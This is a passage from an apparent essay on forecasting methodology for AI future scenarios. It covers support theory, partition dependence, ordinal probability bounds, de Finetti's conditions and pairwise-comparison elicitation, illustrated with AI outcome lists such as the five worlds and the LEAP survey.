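Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a broader account of why wording matters. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a *support*, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person takes into account. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

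P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The second part of the theory concerns *unpacking*, which means replacing a broad description with a list of its parts. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use the example of homicide, which must be the work of either an acquaintance or a stranger:

s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger)

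Mentioning the parts of an event can raise the support for it, and judging each part separately can raise that support further. A list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or draw their attention to ones they already knew about.

People who judge several options one at a time will therefore give probabilities that are too high in total. Suppose a list has four AI scenarios, each with a support of 3. Someone who keeps all four in mind gives each of them 3/12, or 25%. If the same person is asked only about one of the four, Futurama, the alternative is "not Futurama", which covers the other three scenarios without naming them. If that vague description gets a support of 6 instead of the full 9, Futurama gets 3/(3 + 6), or 33%. Four judgments like this add up to 133%.

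In an experiment by Koehler and colleagues, 115 people judged how likely various students were to be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, given one course each student had taken. These were the only possible majors, but the questions came one at a time and in mixed order. Only seven participants gave probabilities whose total per student averaged 100% or less.

The excess grew when the course was one that social scientists typically take, such as statistics, because it was then some evidence for every major. Koehler and colleagues call this the *enhancement effect*. AI forecasts could easily show the same effect. News of a powerful new model is evidence for a great boom, for mass unemployment and for loss of control over AI, and a person who considers these futures separately may raise the probability of each without lowering any of the others.

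Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a heart-attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
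| Total | 164% |

The excess disappeared when there were only two options. Among medical students who read about the same patient, one group put the chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and another put the chance of dying at 21%, for a total of 99%. This suggests that people don't simply exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked about. The excess appears when the alternative groups together several possibilities without listing them.

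Even senior policymakers often give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 of them at the 2015 Paris climate summit, more than half of whom were active negotiators. They gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. Only 18% gave four numbers that added up to 100%. The researchers rescaled the answers, which is the usual remedy, but they suggest that totals above 100% may arise because people start from a probability of one half for every option ("either it happens or it doesn't"). If so, rescaling can't recover what people believe. Someone who answers 50% four times ends up with 25% four times, which looks like a considered view that all four ranges are equally likely.

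Thinking through scenarios in detail can make people's probabilities less coherent. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed possible futures for a country, including the break-up of Canada. Their probabilities for these futures rose, and the totals exceeded 100%. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers Tetlock called foxes, whom he contrasted with hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, when events surprised them they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Their openness to changing their minds apparently also made it harder for them to dismiss a persuasive scenario.

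Training may help a little. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on a world politics tournament that began in 2011. Some participants received about 45 minutes of training in the use of scenarios, including a warning against giving a complete list of outcomes a total above 100%. They forecast more accurately than people with no training, but less accurately than a group whose training concentrated on past frequencies and on averaging several estimates. The scenario training also covered other things, so the improvement can't be attributed to the warning alone.

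### How the number of options pulls on the answers

Most AI exercises make respondents' probabilities total 100%, as Metaculus does with the five worlds, but the answers still depend on how the organizer divides up the future. The psychologist Craig Fox and his colleagues call this *partition dependence*. People seem to start by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers end up too close to 1 divided by the number of options.

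Even the phrasing of a single question can suggest how many options there are. In 2003 Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on a Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday is hottest or that it isn't, while the second brings to mind seven days. People gave higher probabilities for the first wording, as you would expect if they started from 1/2 with that wording and 1/7 with the second.

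For example, suppose a respondent would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10% if the list of scenarios had no influence. Suppose also that their answer is a weighted average, with invented weights of 60% on this belief and 40% on an equal share for every option. The first list has four scenarios: little change, steady gains, a golden age and AI catastrophe. The second list has six, because it splits the catastrophe into an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and a war started by AI.

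| List | Equal share for catastrophe | Calculation | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four scenarios | 1/4 = 25% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25% | 16% |
| Six scenarios | 3/6 = 50% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% | 26% |

The total has risen by ten percentage points, although the respondent has learned nothing new about AI. When an analyst gives every scenario the same probability, the list determines the whole answer. Here it determines only part of the answer, so the effect is harder to spot. The numbers look like personal judgments and differ between respondents, even though the list has pushed them all in the same direction.

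People with firm knowledge should need to rely less on splitting probability equally among the scenarios. This is unlikely to help much with AI scenarios set decades ahead, because nobody's knowledge of them is very firm.

### What happens to "none of these"

A catch-all makes a list of scenarios complete, but people tend to give it too little probability. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the classic demonstration in 1978. They used a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the reasons why something might fail, in this case why a car won't start. Its branches covered the battery, the fuel system and so on, with a final one for all other problems. When the researchers left out several branches, the missing causes belonged under "all other problems", but people, including experienced mechanics, raised that branch's share by far too little.

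Redelmeier and colleagues found the same pattern with 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young actress with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave these three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although the four options cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second. All the doctors knew that their numbers had to add up to 100%, so checking the totals would not have revealed the inconsistency.

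Such lists can also affect decisions. In another of the team's experiments, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also mentioned four more serious possibilities. A minister who reads a list of AI scenarios may likewise prepare more for the scenarios it names.

However, naming more scenarios can make an outcome feel more likely. In 1998 the psychologists Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells described the *alternative-outcomes effect*, in which an outcome feels more likely when the remaining probability is split among many unlikely alternatives than when one alternative has most of it. If you have three of the ten tickets in a raffle, your chance of winning is 30% whether seven other people have one ticket each or one person has all seven, but the first raffle feels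 more promising. People can feel this way even when they know the exact odds, so the effect appears more readily in words such as "fairly likely" than in percentages.

Splitting one scenario into several can change a ranking even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose that someone gives a bad AI future 45%, a good one 35% and little change 20%. The bad future ranks first. If the organizer splits it into three equally likely scenarios, each gets 15% and the good future moves to the top. Splitting a catastrophe can therefore lower its position in the ranking, although it tends to raise the total percentage people give it. A newspaper could then report that experts consider a good future the most likely, even though they give a bad one a higher total probability.

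### Two AI lists under criticism

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, used only three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for reality. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. It can write a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people.

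In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the lowest of the three scenarios was much too advanced to be the bottom of the range. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose. Bouchard also suspected an *anchoring effect*, meaning that the panelists would take the three descriptions as a guide to what was reasonable and shift their answers accordingly. Bouchard proposed a lowest scenario with little or no progress.

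Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that "best matching" covers every future, since a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario better than the other two. The instructions also acknowledged that people might expect slow progress in some abilities and fast progress in others. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other questions in the survey covered the extremes. Murphy added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. But he agreed that the report should have used the words "best matching" when presenting the results.

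Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, also defended the question. He noted that the average prediction for the slow scenario was only 28%, and took this as a sign that most respondents didn't find that scenario wildly wrong as a minimum. Bouchard answered, correctly, that nobody can detect the influence of a wording from the answers to that wording alone. If the list had pushed people towards faster progress, the figure for "slow" would also be low.

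Murphy's defence shows that the list was complete and that a believer in stagnation had a correct answer to give, but it doesn't show that the list was neutral. A panelist with no view might give each of the three scenarios a third, which puts 67% on moderate or rapid progress. With a fourth scenario for stagnation, the same panelist would give each a quarter, which puts only 50% on moderate or rapid progress.

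The complaint about the content of the slow scenario has held up less well. By late 2026 AI models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious for 2030. The household robots may still be ambitious, since Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect robots of this kind until mid-2032. The description combines so many abilities that some are bound to arrive years before others, and respondents have to decide for themselves which ones count most.

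Aaronson and Barak's five worlds can also be criticized for presenting extreme cases as whole categories. The branches of their decision tree cover nearly every future, but the scenarios at the ends of the branches are described narrowly. One branch includes every future in which AI transforms civilization beyond recognition with bad results, but its scenario, Paperclipalypse, describes human extinction. A respondent might assign 4% to extinction and another 6% to a future in which people survive under the rule of hostile AIs. That respondent should give Paperclipalypse 4% if the question is about the scenario as described, and 10% if it is about the whole branch.

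The list has a similar gap in the middle. If AI turns out to matter about as much as the internet, its effects will be too large for a fizzle but smaller than those of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters have to assign that future to AI-Fizzle, Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and their percentages don't show which they chose. The extreme descriptions may also lower some estimates, because someone who finds extinction far-fetched may give Paperclipalypse 1% without considering the milder futures on the same branch.

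Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare equally specific possibilities, and the same advice applies here. An organizer could use the branches as the options ("civilization changes beyond recognition, and the result is bad for people") and offer the five worlds as examples. The result would be duller to read but easier to interpret.

### Tests that an organizer can run

An easy way to measure most of these effects is to give randomly chosen halves of the panel different versions of the exercise. The simplest variation is the order of the scenarios, though it is hard to predict when order will matter. Tversky and Kahneman found that it made no difference which of two statements about Linda came first, but in one of their questions about heart attacks among 100 men, reversing the order cut the share of conjunction errors from 25% to 11%. Shuffling would be confusing when scenarios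 have a natural sequence, as LEAP's do, so it is better to show half the panel the fastest scenario first and the other half the slowest.

In a *split wording* test, half the respondents see a scenario with its causes and details, and half see only the outcome. If the detailed version gets a higher probability, the story has raised people's estimates. Even small changes in wording can have a large effect. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for the full automation of every *occupation*. Bouchard cited this 69-year gap as a reason to test LEAP's wording too. The gap isn't purely an effect of one word, because the question about all occupations followed others about particular jobs, and some respondents may have thought that tasks and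 occupations require different things. But its size surprised the survey team, who would not have discovered it with a single version.

Half of the panel can see the *catch-all* as a plain "none of these", while the other half sees it with a few examples, such as a world war that halts AI research or a long stalemate between regulators and companies. If the examples raise its share, the panelists who saw the plain version probably gave it too little probability and the named scenarios too much.

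The most revealing test has half the panel judge "AI catastrophe" as a single scenario and the other half judge its three parts, whose probabilities the organizer then adds up. The two totals should agree. Ho and colleagues built a check of this kind into their study of carbon emissions. They divided the same range into six intervals in three different ways and randomly assigned each of 44 experts to one of the three divisions. If the panel only ranks the scenarios, the organizer can't add up the parts, but can still compare the order of the scenarios that appear on both lists. That order should stay the same, because splitting the catastrophe gives nobody a reason to move Futurama from above AI-Fizzle to below it.

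As a rule of thumb, these tests need about 16 × (*spread* ÷ *gap*)² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two averages at the usual level of statistical significance. Here *spread* is the standard deviation of individual answers, and *gap* is the difference between the averages. If the spread is 20 percentage points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 64 people per group. Metaculus's workshop had about 20 participants, too few to detect a gap of that size reliably.

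A small panel can instead ask every respondent about a catastrophe both as a single scenario and split into parts. This is a poor way to measure the effect of splitting, because respondents can notice a mismatch between their answers and correct it. But it may well give better answers, since someone who puts 16% on the catastrophe and a total of 26% on its parts has to decide which number they believe.

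## What does an order of likelihood tell us about the probabilities?

When a panel ranks the scenarios by likelihood without giving percentages, the organizer can still use simple arithmetic to work out limits on what the percentages could be.

Suppose someone ranks n scenarios from most to least likely, and exactly one of them will fit the world at the horizon. Call their probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ and the total is 1. The top probability, p₁, can be anywhere from 1/n to 1, because the largest of n numbers can't be below their average. From second place down, pₖ can be anywhere from 0 to 1/k. It can be 0 because the top scenario may have probability 1. It can't be more than 1/k because the first k scenarios, each at least as probable as the one in place k, would then total more than 1.

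Here are the limits for a list of five scenarios, with the percentages of two invented respondents, Hanna and Piotr. Both rank Futurama first, followed by AI-Dystopia, AI-Fizzle, Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

| Scenario | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Hanna | Piotr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 20% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| AI-Dystopia | 0% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| AI-Fizzle | 0% | 33% | 15% | 10% |
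| Singularia | 0% | 25% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Paperclipalypse | 0% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |

Like Nadia and Ines earlier, Hanna and Piotr rank the scenarios in the same order, but Hanna thinks human extinction is 25 times as likely as Piotr does.

Orders can also exaggerate disagreement. Suppose one person gives the five scenarios 21%, 20.5%, 20%, 19.5% and 19%, and another gives them 19%, 19.5%, 20%, 20.5% and 21%. Their orders are exact opposites, but their probabilities for any scenario differ by at most two percentage points. Someone who compared only the orders would conclude that Hanna and Piotr agree perfectly and that these two disagree completely.

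Even one percentage narrows the limits a good deal. If Hanna adds that Futurama has a 40% chance, the other four scenarios share 60%, so AI-Dystopia must have at least 15% and Paperclipalypse can still have anything from 0% to 15%. An organizer who cares about extinction should therefore ask for Paperclipalypse's percentage instead of Futurama's.

### The corner points

The extreme cases for a list of five are easy to write down:

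- (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0)
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0)
- (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0)
- (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5)

Every set of probabilities that fits the order is a weighted average of these five. The weight on the corner point in line k is k × (pₖ − pₖ₊₁), counting the probability after the last one as 0. Hanna's weights are 10%, 30%, 15%, 20% and 25%. (If the order rules out ties, most of the corner points don't quite fit it, but probabilities that do fit can come as close to them as you like.)

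More generally, as Regoli explains in *Comparative Probability Orderings* (1998), if someone compares events built from a finite number of basic outcomes, and the comparisons don't contradict one another, the probabilities that fit them form a region with a finite number of corners. A total or an average reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, so its limits are easy to find. For example, the combined probability of Singularia and Paperclipalypse is 0 at the first three corners, 1/4 at the fourth and 2/5 at the fifth. So from the order alone, we know only that their combined probability is at most 40%.

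### Turning an order into numbers

Analysts often need single figures, not ranges, and several formulas will produce them from an order alone. Most of these *surrogate probabilities* began as a way to weight the criteria in a decision, such as price and safety when choosing a car. Danielson and colleagues adapted four of them to probabilities. For the scenario in place i out of n:

- **Rank sum** gives n points to the first scenario, n − 1 to the second and so on down to 1, then divides by the total: (n + 1 − i) / (1 + 2 + … + n).
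- **Rank reciprocal** uses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the points: (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).
- **Rank order centroid** is (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n.
- **Sum reciprocal** blends the first two. It adds 1/i to (n + 1 − i)/n and rescales the results to total 1.

For five scenarios they give:

| Formula | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
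| Rank reciprocal | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rank order centroid | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The centroid has the clearest justification, because it is the plain average of the corner points. The first scenario gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, which is 0.46, and the last gets (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1/5) / 5, which is 0.04. The centroid is also the average of all the sets of probabilities that fit the order, if we count them all as equally plausible. That assumption is the principle of insufficient reason again, applied to sets of probabilities instead of scenarios, and people's beliefs may not be spread so evenly.

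Each formula also fixes the pattern of gaps between successive probabilities. In the rank sum formula, the gaps are all equal. In the reciprocal and centroid formulas, they shrink towards the bottom of the list, a pattern that *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) describes as prevalent in weights of this kind. If someone believes that five scenarios have probabilities of 45%, 44%, 5%, 4% and 2%, the centroid formula converts their ranking to 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%, which puts the second scenario 18 points too low.

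Danielson and colleagues tested the formulas on two million simulated decisions. For each decision, a computer randomly drew "true" probabilities and values for the possible results of several options. It then replaced the true probabilities with surrogates based only on their order. A formula scored a hit if the same option still had the best expected value. With six options and six possible results each, the four formulas scored between 78% and 81%, while picking an option at random would score 17%.

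The scores depend on how the computer draws the true probabilities. If it draws each one separately between 0% and 100% and then rescales them so they total 100%, the rank sum does best. If it draws sets that total 100% from the start, the centroid does best, because the centroid is the average of such sets. Danielson and colleagues say that nobody can determine which method better resembles a human mind, so they used a half-and-half mixture and looked for formulas that worked acceptably with both. They drew the values of the outcomes from a uniform range, so no outcome was thousands of times worse than the rest, as extinction might be. They report that other ways of drawing the values made no significant difference, but extinction would be a very extreme case.

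They also tested the version in which people mark the size of each step. The four marks run from 0 places for "equally probable" to 3 for "much more probable", so a big step leaves a gap in the ranking. The formulas then use the new positions. In the six-by-six case, the best score rose from 81% with the order alone to 86% with all four marks. But with twelve options and twelve results for each, the rank reciprocal's score fell from 68% to 62% when the simulated respondents could use the whole scale.

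None of this fixes the probabilities at the bottom of the list. The centroid always gives the last of n scenarios 1/n², which is 4% for five scenarios and 1% for ten. So an organizer who adds five dull scenarios above Paperclipalypse cuts the surrogate probability of human extinction by three quarters. On the original list, Piotr's 0.2% becomes 4% with the centroid and almost 9% with the rank reciprocal. Hanna gets the same figures. Marking the steps helps Piotr only a little. Even if he marks every one "much more probable", the extended rank sum still gives Paperclipalypse 2.9%, the lowest figure any set of marks can produce. If a report based on surrogates puts the chance of a last-place catastrophe at 4%, that number comes from the formula and the length of the list, not from any probability the respondents gave.

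### Ranking combinations of scenarios

People can also compare combinations of scenarios, such as whether "AI-Dystopia or Paperclipalypse" is more likely than Futurama. The order of the single scenarios doesn't settle this. Hanna gives the two bad futures a total of 35% and Futurama 40%. Someone with the same order but percentages of 30, 28, 20, 12 and 10 gives the two bad futures a total of 38% and Futurama 30%.

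Asking whether Futurama is more likely than the other four scenarios together is the same as asking whether its probability is above 50%. Piotr would say yes and Hanna would say no. When three scenarios are ranked without ties, the only comparison left open is whether the top one is more likely than the other two together, so there are two ways to complete the order. OEIS's *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 14 ways for four scenarios, 516 for five and 124,187 for six. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko explain in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) that each of these complete orders fits its own region of possible probabilities. As a person compares more combinations, the region that fits their answers shrinks.

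But the comparisons have to be consistent. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting definition of probability, also tried to state what consistency requires without using numbers. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* lists de Finetti's conditions. Below, A ≽ B means that A is at least as likely as B, and A ≻ B means that A is more likely than B. Ω is an event that is certain to happen, and ∅ is one that can't happen.

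| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Nontriviality | A certain event is more likely than an impossible one | Ω ≻ ∅ |
| Nonnegativity | Nothing is less likely than an impossible event | A ≽ ∅ |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as likely as B, and B as C, then A is at least as likely as C | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Totality | Any two events can be compared | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
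| Quasi-additivity | Adding the same separate event to both sides changes nothing | If C overlaps neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C |

By the last condition, if AI-Dystopia is more likely than AI-Fizzle, then "AI-Dystopia or Singularia" must be more likely than "AI-Fizzle or Singularia". Probabilities behave this way because adding the same number to both sides of an inequality doesn't change its direction. The conjunction rule also follows. Linda being a bank teller who isn't a feminist is at least as likely as an impossible event. Adding "Linda is a feminist bank teller" to both sides shows that "Linda is a bank teller" is at least as likely as "Linda is a feminist bank teller".

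Totality is the least realistic of the five. Konek has no opinion on whether copper passing £2 a pound by a certain year is more likely than nickel passing £3, and doesn't consider them equally likely either. In *Subjective multi-prior probability*, Alon and Lehrer (2012) show how to do without totality by using a set of probability assignments, as with Nadia's ranges earlier. One event counts as at least as likely as another only if every assignment in the set gives it at least as high a probability.

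### De Finetti's conjecture and its failure

In the 1930s de Finetti proved that an order satisfying his conditions determines exact probabilities if people can also compare the events with any number of extra, equally likely events. Later writers suggested using imaginary coin tosses as the extra events. Snow (2005) writes in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* that de Finetti would have been reluctant to do this, because he doubted that coins or anything else had "objective" probabilities. In 1949 George Polya argued that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. De Finetti replied with the conjecture that, even without the extra events, at least one set of probabilities fits any complete order on a finite list of events that satisfies his conditions.

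Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959 with an example that has five basic outcomes. Here it is with the AI scenarios in place of their letters. Imagine a respondent who ranks the single scenarios as Hanna does and also makes these four judgments:

1. AI-Dystopia is more likely than "AI-Fizzle or Paperclipalypse".
2. "AI-Fizzle or Singularia" is more likely than "AI-Dystopia or Paperclipalypse".
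3. "Futurama or Paperclipalypse" is more likely than "AI-Dystopia or AI-Fizzle".
4. "AI-Dystopia, AI-Fizzle or Paperclipalypse" is more likely than "Futurama or Singularia".

No probabilities can satisfy all four judgments, even though each looks reasonable and no two of them contradict each other. If we write the judgments as inequalities between probabilities and add them up, each side of the sum contains the probabilities of AI-Dystopia, AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse twice, and those of Futurama and Singularia once. The two sides are therefore equal, but the judgments require the left side to be greater.

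De Finetti's conditions don't detect this contradiction, because they mostly apply to one or two comparisons at a time and the contradiction depends on all four. *Comparative Probability Orders and the Flip Relation* (Conder, Searles and Slinko, 2007) gives an order of the 32 possible combinations that contains these four judgments and satisfies every condition. With the ranking of the five single scenarios fixed and no ties, 546 complete orders satisfy de Finetti's conditions, and only 30 of those cannot be produced by any assignment of probabilities.

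If the scenarios, in Hanna's order, have 10, 7, 5, 4 and 2 chances out of 28, all four comparisons are exact ties: 7 against 7, 9 against 9, 12 against 12 and 14 against 14. You can adjust the probabilities slightly so that the first three comparisons come out the way the respondent wants, but the fourth must then come out the other way. The respondent broke each tie separately, without noticing that the first three results determine the fourth.

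Snow explains the mistake in terms of bets. Suppose each combination has a ticket that pays a dollar if one of its scenarios comes true. The respondent prefers the first ticket in each of the four pairs, so they should expect the four preferred tickets to pay more in total than the four rejected ones. But each set of four pays two dollars if AI-Dystopia, AI-Fizzle or Paperclipalypse comes true, and one dollar otherwise. If the respondent held the rejected tickets and was willing to pay a cent for each swap, they would spend four cents to get a set that pays the same amount.

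Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, which the logician Dana Scott simplified in 1964. Take two equally long lists of events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, in which an event may appear more than once. Suppose that, whatever happens, the two lists will contain the same number of true events. Then a consistent person can't judge every A at least as likely as the B in the same position and at least one A strictly more likely. In symbols, if Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i, then Bᵢ ≽ Aᵢ for every i. Logicians call this the *finite cancellation* condition, and the four judgments above violate it.

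Finite cancellation has to hold for lists of every length. Together with nontriviality, nonnegativity and totality, it guarantees that some set of probabilities fits the order. This works because every comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities. If a finite collection of such inequalities has no solution, you can add up some of them, repeating a few if necessary, to get an impossible statement like the one above, and finite cancellation rules out such sums.

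How much checking this takes depends on the number of scenarios. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, explain that de Finetti's conditions are enough for up to four scenarios. With five, any contradiction can be found among four or fewer different comparisons. With seven, some orders pass every test that uses six or fewer comparisons, even though no probabilities fit them. An organizer can leave the search to a computer, which will either find probabilities that fit the answers or show that there are none.

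Few organizers will ask about enough combinations for this trap to matter. Most will find it more useful to add the extra events that de Finetti wanted to avoid, such as coin tosses. Five heads in a row has a chance of about 3%, and eight in a row about 0.4%. Hanna would say that Paperclipalypse is more likely than five heads in a row, and Piotr that it is less likely than eight. Neither has to name a percentage, but their answers show a disagreement that couldn't be seen from their orders of likelihood. Organizers can also ask people how many times more likely one scenario is than another, though that is harder to answer.

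### When an order is enough for a decision

Whether an order is enough to act on depends on what is at stake in each scenario. The retraining programme discussed earlier was worthwhile if the chance of mass displacement was above 10%. If an official ranks mass displacement first of five scenarios, it has at least a 20% chance, so the order alone justifies the programme. If it ranks second or lower, its probability could be close to zero or well above 10%, and the official needs a numerical estimate. An order can also rule out a policy. A scenario ranked fourth has at most a 25% chance, so a programme that needs at least a 30% chance to be worthwhile isn't justified.

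The corner points also help us compare policies that have effects in several scenarios, as most do. *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities*, a paper in operations research, compares strategies when the probabilities are known only through inequalities and bounds. For a simple order, we can list how much better plan A does than plan B in each scenario, from the most likely to the least likely, and keep a running total. If the total never goes below zero, A has at least as high an expected value as B for every set of probabilities that fits the order. This works because the running total after k scenarios, divided by k, is A's expected advantage at the corner point that splits the probability equally among the top k, and every other set of probabilities that fits the order is a weighted average of the corner points.

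Say that A beats B by 3 points in Futurama, loses by 2 in AI-Dystopia, wins by 1 in AI-Fizzle, loses by 2 in Singularia and ties in Paperclipalypse. The running totals are 3, 1, 2, 0 and 0. None is negative, so A is the safe choice for Hanna, Piotr and anyone else who shares their order, even though it does worse in two of the five scenarios.

Now suppose that A also gives up a last line of defence against extinction, and so loses by 100 points in Paperclipalypse. The final total is −100, and the order alone no longer shows whether A or B is better. With Hanna's percentages A is worse than B by about 4.5 points on average, and with Piotr's it is better by about 1.1. Cases that an order can't settle are common, according to *Decision theory, strict ranking of probabilities, and statistical dominance*, which applies tests of this kind to employment planning and transport investment. They are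 especially likely with AI, because the least likely scenario often has the most at stake, and the order constrains its probability least.

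## Does comparing scenarios two at a time work better than asking for percentages?

Ranking scenarios by likelihood doesn't show how much likelier one is than another, so most organizers will want numbers too. Asking for percentages is the direct way to get them, but it has the drawbacks already described. Por and Budescu (2017), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*, tried an indirect way. For each pair of possible outcomes, respondents picked the likelier one and judged how many times likelier it was. Por and Budescu then used a short calculation to convert these ratios into probabilities.

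### From ratios to probabilities

An invented respondent, Tomas, compares the three scenarios from the earlier list: AI has changed the world for the better, changed it for the worse, or changed it little. He thinks "better" is twice as likely as "worse", "worse" is twice as likely as "little change", and "better" is three times as likely as "little change". These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that "better" is four times as likely as "little change", not three.

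The answers go into a square table, or matrix. Each cell shows how many times as likely the row's scenario is as the column's.

| | Better | Worse | Little change | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 54% |
| Worse | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Little change | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.55 | 16% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three numbers (with n scenarios, the nth root of the product of n numbers). For the top row, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 3, or 1.82. The three means add up to 3.37, and dividing each by 3.37 gives the probabilities.

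Under these probabilities, "better" is 3.3 times as likely as "little change", and both of Tomas's 2s become 1.82. The calculation changes every answer by about 10% because it can't identify which one was the mistake.

An ordinary average would not work as well, since it treats 4 as much further from 1 than 1/4 is, although "four times as likely" and "a quarter as likely" are the same judgment from opposite sides. *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure* explains that the geometric means are the best fit by least squares on a logarithmic scale, where the two are equally far from 1. It also gives a measure of inconsistency:

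S² = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ln rᵢⱼ − ln(gᵢ / gⱼ)]² / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

Here rᵢⱼ is the ratio in row i and column j, and gᵢ is the geometric mean of row i. In Tomas's table, each of the six off-diagonal cells has an error of 0.096 on the logarithmic scale. The squared errors add up to 0.055, and dividing by 2 × 1 gives an S² of about 0.028, compared with 0 for perfectly consistent answers.

S² is worth checking before using the probabilities, because contradictory answers can produce the same probabilities as consistent ones. Suppose someone says that "better" is twice as likely as "worse", "worse" twice as likely as "little change", and "little change" twice as likely as "better". Every row then has a geometric mean of 1, so each scenario gets a third. Someone who considers the three equally likely would get the same probabilities, but their S² would be 0 instead of 1.44.

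The acceptable level of inconsistency depends on the number of options being compared. *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure* simulated thousands of sets of random answers. With six options and answers given on a sliding scale, only about 5% of the random sets had an inconsistency score (S²) below 1.1 or 1.2, so a respondent's answers are hard to distinguish from guessing if they score higher than that.

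An older method, the analytic hierarchy process, calculates the probabilities from the matrix's principal eigenvector. *An eigenvalue method of obtaining subjective probabilities* (Yager, 1979) applied this approach to beliefs. The eigenvector and geometric mean methods always agree for three scenarios, but they can differ for more scenarios if the answers are inconsistent. In simulations by Williams and Crawford, the geometric mean came closer to the true values in between half and 92% of cases, and its advantage was largest when the list was long and the answers were noisy.

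### Why pairs might be easier to judge

Ho and colleagues' study of carbon emissions is the closest thing to a real AI exercise of this kind. They give several reasons to expect better answers when people compare scenarios in pairs. People find it more natural to compare two things than to judge one in isolation. They don't have to make percentages add up to 100%, because the calculation does that. And since each question names both scenarios, people should look for reasons for and against each, not just one.

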